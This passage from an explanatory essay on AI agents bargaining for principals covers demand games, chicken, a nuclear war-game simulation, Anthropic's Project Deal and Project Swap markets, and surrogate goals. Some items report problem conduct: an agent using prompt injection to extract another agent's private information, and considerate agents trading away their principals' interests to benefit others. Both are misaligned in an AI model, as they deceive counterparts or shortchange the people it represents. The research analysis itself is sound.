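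They also need to run every pair in both roles. In this invented example, agent A always demands 50, agent B demands 40 or 60 with equal probability, and agent C demands 65 as a seller and 35 as a buyer. All three demand 50 on average, yet they clash at very different rates:

| Seller | Clashes with A as buyer | With B as buyer | With C as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| B | 50% | 25% | 0% |
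| C | 100% | 100% | 0% |

In self-play the three agents clash in 0, 25 and 0 per cent of negotiations, an average of 8 per cent. Over all nine pairings the average is 36 per cent. Agent C seems perfectly accommodating when it bargains with itself, but it never reaches a deal when it sells to either of the other agents.

Researchers should report the surplus destroyed alongside the clash rate, because a failed negotiation destroys more when the zone of possible agreement is wider. In this example, the pairs lose an average of 41 of every 100, with 36 lost to clashes and 5 to money that nobody claimed. In a negotiation with several rounds, researchers would count a clash only when both sides had stopped changing their demands, and would leave out pairs that ran out of time.

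Researchers can also use the same matrix to work out which agents principals would choose. Smithline and colleagues (2025) did this for bargaining between language models using meta-game analysis, which treats the choice of an agent as a move in a larger game. Researchers average what each agent earns against every other, then look for a mix of agents at which no principal would gain by switching. The calculation that gave *q* = 1/3 is a small meta-game with assumed earnings, while the experiments use measured earnings. The results can differ from a tournament ranking. In a tournament with one firm agent and four soft ones, the firm agent comes first with an average of 60 to the others' 40, but if every principal then chose it, they would all earn nothing. As in a tournament, the results depend on which agents the researchers include.

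### What models demand

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 classic games, including the Nash demand game with 100 tokens. Sixteen of the models, mostly cheaper ones, played against each other and against copies of themselves. Their average demands ranged from 32 to 51 tokens. Two models at the top of that range would together ask for 102 tokens, two more than the 100 available, while two at the bottom would leave 36 unclaimed. The averages therefore suggest that models more often ask for too little than too much.

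Affonso does not report how often demands clashed, and the average demands don't show it. A model that chooses at random between demanding 30 and 60, with equal probability, averages 45 but clashes with a copy of itself a quarter of the time, when both demand 60. The players also saw the results of all earlier rounds, so the averages mix first demands with reactions to previous clashes.

Affonso concludes that how much a model demands is unrelated to how readily it cooperates in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do. However, in the same study, Anthropic's models, whose strongest versions cooperated most, demanded only 32 to 41 per cent, while OpenAI's newest models, some of which almost never cooperated, demanded more. This pattern does not show that cooperativeness lowers demands, because developers differ in many other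 ways.

The models were also cautious in chicken. Twenty of the 25 chose to go straight in less than 9% of rounds (a risk-taking score below 0.09), so two of them choosing independently would crash in fewer than 1 round in 100. The nine frontier models in the study met only scripted opponents, usually once per condition, so their results can't show how two of them would do against each other.

### Claiming the same item

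Failing to reach a deal does more harm when the conflict also carries a penalty. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) uses a game called the Bargaining Table, adapted from an earlier experiment with students. Two players have squares on a nine-by-nine board with several discs of different values. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20 per cent of its value.

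The researchers combined recorded human choices with those of language models and simple programs. The greedy program claims every disc for itself. These are the total payoffs over the games:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| Greedy program | Person | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |
| Person | Greedy program | −10.6 | 40.2 | 29.6 |
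| Greedy program | Greedy program | −20.8 | −20.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Person | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |
| Person | GPT-OSS 120B | 27.7 | 33.6 | 61.3 |

Two greedy programs disagree about every disc and each lose a fifth of the total value, so the discs must be worth 104 in all. People together earned about half of that, and pairs of a person and GPT-OSS 120B earned about 59 per cent. The language model behaved much like a program that gives each disc to the nearest player. Nearness to a square is what Schelling called a focal point, a solution that stands out to both sides without discussion. Aharon and colleagues also found that models from the same family coordinated better in other games without communication, where the players had to pick the same item from a list.

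A greedy player 1 earned 37.5 against people in this game, instead of 23.8. We can use the table to build a rough meta-game in which principals choose only between playing like the students and claiming everything. Claiming everything earns more as long as fewer than about 57 per cent of the other agents are greedy. At about 57 per cent, both players are greedy in about a third of pairs, and the average pair earns only about 10 of the 104. This assumes that people's choices stay the same when their opponents get greedier, and real people would probably adapt. Still, the example shows that a market can lose most of its value even when every principal chooses sensibly.

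Telling a model to be greedy had much less effect than using a greedy program. GPT-OSS 120B earned 27.3 as player 1 when the prompt told it to maximise its own payoff, slightly less than the 28.5 it earned without the instruction. An agent's own payoff was a poor guide to the damage it did. The smaller GPT-OSS 20B also earned 28.5, but the person it played against got 18.8, compared with 32.0 against the larger model, so the pair's total was 13 points lower. All these models faced recorded human choices, so the experiment does not show how often two language models would claim the same disc.

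### Swerving and going straight

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrapped games such as chicken in realistic stories about high-stakes AI risks, including autonomous weapons. They had 15 models advise each party separately, and in the main results the same model advised both. They report that both sides swerved in 77 per cent of the 379 chicken stories. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because the score behind it also counts stories in which only one side swerved if the combined payoff was the same as when both did. The score ranged from 92 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 36 per cent for Qwen3 8B.

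Models did worse in stories with the structure that game theorists call the battle of the sexes, where both parties gain if they choose the same option but each prefers a different one. The models chose the same option in 47 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing coins. They would fail to agree if both sides held out for their own favourite or if both gave way, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

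Telling a model what the other side would do made clashes more frequent. Cobben and colleagues gave six models prompts that described binding contracts or an exchange of messages before the choice. In scenarios based on the game of chicken, mutual crashes rose from 6 per cent to 38 per cent with contracts and 26 per cent with messages. A model that had learned the other side would swerve often went straight. The other side was a copy of the same model, so it could reason the same way and go straight too. Schelling's buyer avoided such a clash because only one party was bound and the other knew it.

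Showing the models the payoffs as numbers also made them more self-interested. Across chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, it lowered the rate of outcomes with the highest combined payoff by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Bargaining agents nearly always work with explicit numbers, so testing models with stories without numbers may make them look more willing to yield than they would be when negotiating a price.

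On average across all the games, the rate of outcomes with the highest combined payoff was 6 points lower when different models were paired than in self-play. The most cooperative models bore most of that loss. The models were advising someone else on a single choice and could not make counteroffers, so these rates don't measure how often negotiations fail.

### Agents that never concede

The most extreme refusal to yield comes from a war game in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Both sides chose their moves at the same time, from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Eight of the options were concessions, and no model chose any of them in more than 300 turns. The mildest move any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted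 for 6.9 per cent of choices.

Threats also usually failed to make the other side yield, with opponents backing down after only 25 per cent of the 268 moves that signalled or used nuclear weapons. Claude Sonnet 4 usually did what it had publicly announced when the stakes were low, but at the middle and upper levels of escalation it went further than announced in 60 to 70 per cent of its moves. An opponent that can't tell from these signals how far the other side will go doesn't know when it must give way to avoid a collision.

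Payne concludes that conflict came faster when both sides found each other credible. The games in which a model played itself support this only weakly. Two copies of Claude, each credible to the other, used nuclear weapons by turn 4, and their game ended at turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 were just as credible to each other, but they didn't use nuclear weapons until turn 6, and their game lasted 40 turns. Two copies of Gemini had low credibility and used nuclear weapons on the first turn. Each model played itself only once, so these differences could be due to chance.

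The war game is also a poor guide to price negotiation. It ended with a winner and a loser, so an agent that conceded was usually helping its opponent win. The prompts also cast the leaders as heads of rival powers, one of them inclined to take risks. An agent selling a camera has no enemy to defeat and gains from any price above 100. Still, the results show that models which rarely go straight in a short game of chicken can refuse to make any concessions when the role and the scoring reward it, although the two experiments used partly different models.

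### Knowing what the other side can afford

Knowing each other's limits may not make agents clash less. Hidden limits can make worthwhile trades fail, but *Who Should Know What?* (2026) found that full disclosure of the traders' values lowered total welfare in a market of AI agents.

The demand game suggests one possible explanation. Both players know there is exactly 100 to divide, yet their demands can still total more than 100. Knowing the other side's limit tells an agent whether a deal is possible and how much it could try to take, but it does not settle how to share the gains. A seller who is unsure whether the buyer can pay 120 or 140 has a reason to ask for less than 120. Once the seller knows the buyer can pay 140, it may hold out for 138, while a buyer who knows the seller would accept 100 offers 102.

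GPT-5 did far better in TERMS-Bench once it knew the partner program's limit, but the program did not know GPT-5's limit and could not hold out in the same way. If two agents each knew the other's limit and each insisted on nearly the whole surplus, their demands would add up to almost twice the surplus.

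## How firm should an agent be when it bargains for someone else?

Two agents that each insist on nearly the whole surplus get nothing, but an agent that asks for very little also represents its principal badly. The best demand lies in between and depends on both the principal and the other side.

### The best demand for one principal

Suppose an agent makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand for *x* out of 100, and the other side accepts with probability 1 − *x*/100. Raising the demand from 20 to 80 then cuts the chance of success from 80 to 20 per cent. The average gain is *x*(1 − *x*/100), which reaches its maximum of 25 when the agent demands 50 and succeeds half the time.

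Now suppose that failure also costs the principal 30, perhaps because the camera's owner is moving abroad and would have to pay to store it. The average gain becomes *x*(1 − *x*/100) − 30*x*/100, which simplifies to *x*(70 − *x*)/100. The best demand is now 35:

| Demand | Deals closed | Average gain if failure costs nothing | Average gain if failure costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 16 | 10 |
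| 35 | 65% | 22.75 | 12.25 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 | 10 |
| 80 | 20% | 16 | −8 |

A benchmark that counts a failed negotiation as zero, as TERMS-Bench does, gives its top score to the agent that demands 50. For the owner who is moving abroad, that agent is no better than one that demands 20. A benchmark that averages the surplus share over completed deals only would rank an agent that demands 80 above one that demands 50, and one that demands 99 above both. A benchmark that counts deals would rank the agent that asks for almost nothing highest. Choosing a scoring rule therefore means choosing how firm an agent should be, and the choice suits some principals better than others.

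In general, if the principal loses *c* when there is no deal, the best demand is (100 − *c*)/2. If the principal has a good outside option and gains 20 when there is no deal, *c* is −20 and the best demand rises to 60.

The best demand also depends on the counterpart. Suppose nobody in a market will give up more than 60 of the 100, and the chance of acceptance falls linearly from 100% at a demand of 0 to 0% at a demand of 60. If there is no penalty for failing to reach a deal, the best demand is 30, which earns 15 on average. An agent that still demanded 50 would average about 8.

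Finally, someone who sells one house in ten years can't rely on good and bad outcomes to average out. Economists model a cautious person with a utility function in which each extra unit of money adds less satisfaction. If the principal's satisfaction is the square root of the gain, a gain of 25 is worth half as much as a gain of 100. The best demand is then about 33, the value of *x* that maximises √*x*(1 − *x*/100). This principal gives up about 3 on average to raise the chance of a deal from a half to two thirds. A shop with thousands of small sales has little reason to do the same, because its successes and failures even out. A model that bargains the same way for both could be right for the shop and too firm for the homeowner.

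### What has paid for people and for agents

The formula requires the chance of acceptance at every price, which a real negotiator rarely knows. Experiments can at least show whether firmness usually gets better results. In a 2014 meta-analysis of negotiations over a fixed amount, Joachim Hüffmeier and colleagues compared hard bargaining, with high opening demands and small concessions, with softer strategies that concede more or reciprocate the other side's concessions. Hard bargaining led to better economic results, while soft bargaining led to better feelings between the parties.

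How much the other side's feelings matter depends on the negotiation. A person who sells a camera to a stranger loses little if the buyer leaves annoyed. A person negotiating a salary has to work with the new manager afterwards, so an agent that wins an extra 1,000 a year by irritating that manager may have harmed its principal.

The largest test with AI agents seems to show the opposite. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, and published the results in *PNAS* in 2026. The agents held more than 180,000 negotiations, including some over employment and rental contracts. Warm agents reached more deals, and according to Colliander, who cites MIT Sloan, warm and empathetic agents consistently did better than cold and ruthless ones.

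These results conflict less than they seem to, because an agent can be warm in manner while holding firm on what it will accept. It can thank the other side, ask what it needs and still insist on 60 of the 100. Vaccaro and colleagues treated warmth and dominance as separate qualities, and in an earlier version of their paper the dominant agents were especially good at claiming value. Jobs and leases also have several terms, so an agent that asks questions can find trades that benefit both sides. We can't tell from the competition whether warmth caused the better results, because the entrants wrote their own instructions, and those who thought of making an agent empathetic may also have written better instructions in other ways.

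### Agents that traded for Anthropic's employees

In Anthropic's two markets, agents bargained over real belongings, and their principals took home what the agents got. Before Project Deal, the market for second-hand goods, Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. The agents then posted offers in a shared chat channel, and a program chose at random which agent acted next.

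Anthropic ran the same market four times. In two runs every agent used Opus 4.5, and in the other two each participant had an even chance of getting the weaker Haiku 4.5. Only one of the all-Opus runs led to real exchanges. For the same item, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more than one with Haiku, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. Opus also closed about two more deals per person than Haiku.

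The participants' instructions seemed to matter much less. One wanted to seem nice to coworkers, while another told the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining sold their items for about $6 more, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for this, Anthropic found a difference of about $1, which could be chance. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining paid $0.56 more than other buyers, which could also be chance.

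This is weaker evidence against firm instructions than it sounds. A high asking price is part of firm bargaining, so a comparison that adjusts for it tests only the effect of firmness after the opening demand. The adjustment was still reasonable, because some of those sellers probably had better goods, and there is no way to tell from the data how much of the higher asking prices came from better goods and how much from firmness. The estimate for buyers is also imprecise, because its reported significance level implies that aggressive instructions could have saved a buyer about $3 per item or cost about $4. A saving of $3 would be larger than the advantage of having Opus as the buyer.

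Project Swap, the later market for books, tested instructions more directly. According to Colliander, 201 employees in six offices took part. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to also make sure that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus raised its score by about six times as much.

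Some of the considerate agents deliberately took books that their own principals would like less so that every agent could bring one home, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese report on the experiments. This left their principals slightly worse off. The loss might be larger when more is at stake. A ruthless agent can take little in a swap of unwanted books, but the price of a house can move by thousands.

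### Not knowing what the principal wants

The participants in Project Swap also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well each agent understood its principal. After a chat of about five minutes, the typical agent put 61 per cent of the pairs of books in the same order as its principal, or about 27 of 45, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It also concludes that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their principals, and that they traded well with the information they had.

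Firmness doesn't help an agent that is bargaining for the wrong thing. In Project Deal, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Firmer bargaining might have lowered the price, but he would still have ended up with a snowboard he didn't need.

In the demand example, suppose the agent doesn't know whether failure would cost its principal nothing or 60, and thinks both equally likely. The average cost is 30, so its best demand is 35, with an average gain of 12.25. If it asks first, it can demand 50 when failure costs nothing, for an average gain of 25, and 20 when failure costs 60, for an average gain of 4. Asking raises the overall average to 14.5, a gain of 2.25 for the principal. The agent should ask unless the interruption costs more than this gain.

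In this example, the value of asking grows with the square of the uncertainty. If the cost were either 20 or 40, the answer would be worth only 0.25. An agent should therefore check with its principal about the few things it is very unsure of, such as whether the owner must sell this month, and use its own judgment where the uncertainty is small.

Anthropic is considering, among other questions, how often an agent should check in, according to the *Financial Times* report that Colliander and 凤凰网 summarise. The agents in Project Deal never checked in, and Anthropic says people should not deploy agents this way. The Project Swap report, as Colliander describes it, compares AI agents with human intermediaries. An American stockbroker has to seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers have to pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need a similar certificate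 and a test of whether they have understood their clients.

### Loyalty to one side and the cost to the other

The calculations so far leave out the other side. A chance of acceptance of 1 − *x*/100 fits a counterpart whose limit is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100 and who accepts any demand below it. The average gains of both sides, if failure costs nothing, are then:

| Agent's demand | Principal's gain | Counterpart's gain | Together |
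|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 40 | 24 | 18 | 42 |
| 30 | 21 | 24.5 | 45.5 |

An agent that demands 40 instead of 50 earns its principal 1 less on average, while the other side gains 5.5, partly from the lower price and partly from deals that would otherwise have failed. If every agent demanded 40 and every principal was on each side equally often, each principal would average 21 instead of 18.75. But each principal would do still better if its own agent demanded 50 while the others demanded 40.

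One view is that an agent should be a loyal advocate and demand 50. The money belongs to the principal, so an agent that settles for 40 out of concern for the other side gives away some of it without permission. The other side usually has its own agent. One agent's restraint also doesn't make other agents hold back, so in a market with many firm agents, the principals of restrained agents lose money while others benefit. Principals who don't notice that they have a weaker agent are also just as unlikely to notice one that is soft on purpose.

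The case for restraint starts with scale. A lawyer who bargains hard affects a few dozen negotiations a year, but a widely used model could be on one or both sides of millions, so its habits would work almost like a market rule. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report on experiments with groups of Claude agents, warns that quirks harmless in a single agent may add up to bad results for everyone. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to trade at a scale and speed that people cannot directly oversee, and list systemic economic risk and greater inequality among the dangers. They also consider making the market itself fairer, for example by using auctions to allocate resources.

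Project Deal shows how loyal agents can increase inequality. When an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both sides had Opus. Part of that difference must come from the items sold, since the buyer's model accounts for only about $2.45 when the item is the same. But the buyer with the weaker agent paid every extra dollar the Opus seller gained. Vaccaro told the *Financial Times* that capable models could give negotiating skill to people who could never afford a representative. If the best agents go mainly to those with the most resources, she said, they could instead widen inequality.

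A lawyer can press a client's case as hard as the client wants but may not lie to the other side about important facts. Anthropic has reportedly discussed this combination of loyalty and limits with law firms, though it declined to comment on the talks. People who described the talks to the *Financial Times* said that Anthropic is working on norms for negotiations between models. One question is how suspicious an agent should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". The question is practical, since one agent in Vaccaro's competition used prompt injection to try to trick the other side's agent into revealing private information.

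Limits that bind every agent, such as a ban on this trick, avoid the main objection to restraint, which is that a principal loses by being the only one to comply. An agent's demands are harder to regulate because outsiders don't know what a fair price would be or how badly each side needs the deal, so the principal seems the right person to set them. Anthropic has also explored having the user sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. For the camera, such a document might tell the agent to hold out for 125 from a dealer but take 115 from a neighbour. The agent is still loyal when it accepts the lower price, because the owner chose to be generous to the neighbour.

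### Making failed threats less harmful

Restraint reduces conflict by making agents less firm. Surrogate goals, which Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017, leave the agent as firm as before but reduce the harm when bargaining fails. They apply to threats, where failed bargaining does more damage than a missed sale.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, explain the idea with two business rivals. Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on ads attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob loses the market if the agent gives in, but if it refuses and Alice goes ahead, Bob suffers the attack and Alice has wasted $100.

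Bob can prepare for this by making his agent also care about Alice burning $100, as much as it cares about her spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to work. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

Suppose the advertisements would do $300 of damage and Bob's agent refuses 60 per cent of such threats. Without the surrogate goal, Bob loses an average of $180 to threats that Alice carries out. With it, he loses nothing to them if Alice threatens to burn the money instead. Alice still gets her way 40 per cent of the time and loses $100 the rest of the time.

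The agent has to treat both threats alike. If it refused 90 per cent of the threats to burn money, Alice would go back to threatening to run advertisements. If it refused only 30 per cent, Bob would lose the market more often than before. Alice also has to believe that the agent cares about the burnt money, so Bob needs a way to prove it.

Even then, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, since both work equally well for her. Bob could give her a reason by making his agent slightly less likely to yield to the threat of advertisements. But if Alice overlooked the surrogate goal and threatened advertisements, his agent would refuse more often than he wanted, and he would suffer more attacks.

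Bob could instead commit his agent never to give in to threats. But that makes Alice worse off, so she has a reason to resist it, for example by committing herself first. A surrogate goal leaves her no worse off, and it doesn't require Bob to judge how likely she is to make a threat, as offering her money to leave him alone would.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and colleagues describe surrogate goals as a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. The change is safe if this holds no matter how the agents would have bargained, so the principals don't need to predict who would have won or how often the agents would have clashed.

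In the earlier population, a third of the agents demanded 60, the rest demanded 40, and every agent averaged 40. If all the principals agree that an arbitrator will give each side 20 after a clash, and the agents keep bargaining as before, the average rises to about 42 and nobody is worse off.

But firm agents now earn about 47 on average, so principals keep switching to them until half of the agents are firm and a quarter of the pairs clash. A firm agent then gets 60 half the time and 20 the other half. That averages 40, the same as a soft agent gets, so the whole benefit disappears.

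An arrangement that makes failure less harmful therefore works only if the agents, and the principals who choose them, keep bargaining as if failure were as bad as before. A surrogate goal is meant to achieve this for the agent, which cares about the burnt money even though its principal doesn't, but it does not constrain the principal. If Bob knows that the threats against him have become harmless, he may want a firmer agent than before, and Alice would then be worse off.

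### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether a language model can react in the same way to a harmful threat and its harmless substitute. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a threat to burn money that would cost the threatener the same. In each case the model could only give in or refuse. They tried four methods:

| Method | How it works |
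|---|---|
| Prompting | The prompt explains surrogate goals and gives examples of which threats count |
| Fine-tuning | Further training teaches the model to answer a threat to burn money as it would answer the ordinary threat |
| Three-step scaffolding | Separate prompts detect a threat to burn money, translate it into the ordinary threat, and respond to the translation |
| Scaffolding with a trained translator | The same three steps, with a model fine-tuned for the translation |

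Scaffolding is program code that calls a language model several times and passes the results along. The last step runs in a fresh conversation that mentions neither surrogate goals nor burning money. If the first two steps work perfectly, the model must respond as it would to the ordinary threat, because its input contains only that threat. A model given everything at once might refuse because burning money does its user no harm.

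Fine-tuning and a version of the three-step method worked about equally well, and both did much better than plain prompting. As in the freight experiment, describing a bargaining disposition in a prompt did not reliably make the agent bargain that way.

The researchers also checked whether the methods changed the model's behaviour where it should have stayed the same. Some scenarios contained threats to do something that affected neither the original goal nor the surrogate goal. Others contained no threat but gave the model a chance to stop money from being burned, because a model that took its surrogate goal too literally might give up something its principal valued to save a stranger's money. They also ran standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and truthfulness.

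The three-step method had the fewest side effects, because a model that detects no threat to burn money answers the original question. Prompting and fine-tuning had strong unwanted effects for some models and tests. The three-step method also matches fine-tuning on the main task, so on this evidence it is the best of the four.

The results may not carry over to real negotiations. The fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, which was several years old when the paper appeared, and newer models may follow a prompt about surrogate goals better. An agent that could reply freely, for example by calling the police, would also have to turn its response to the translated threat into a suitable response to the real one. The tests measured only the threatened agent's behavior. Whether an opponent would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat depends on what it can verify about that agent.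 A company that publishes its agent's code could prove the goal more easily than a person who adds a private prompt to a rented model.
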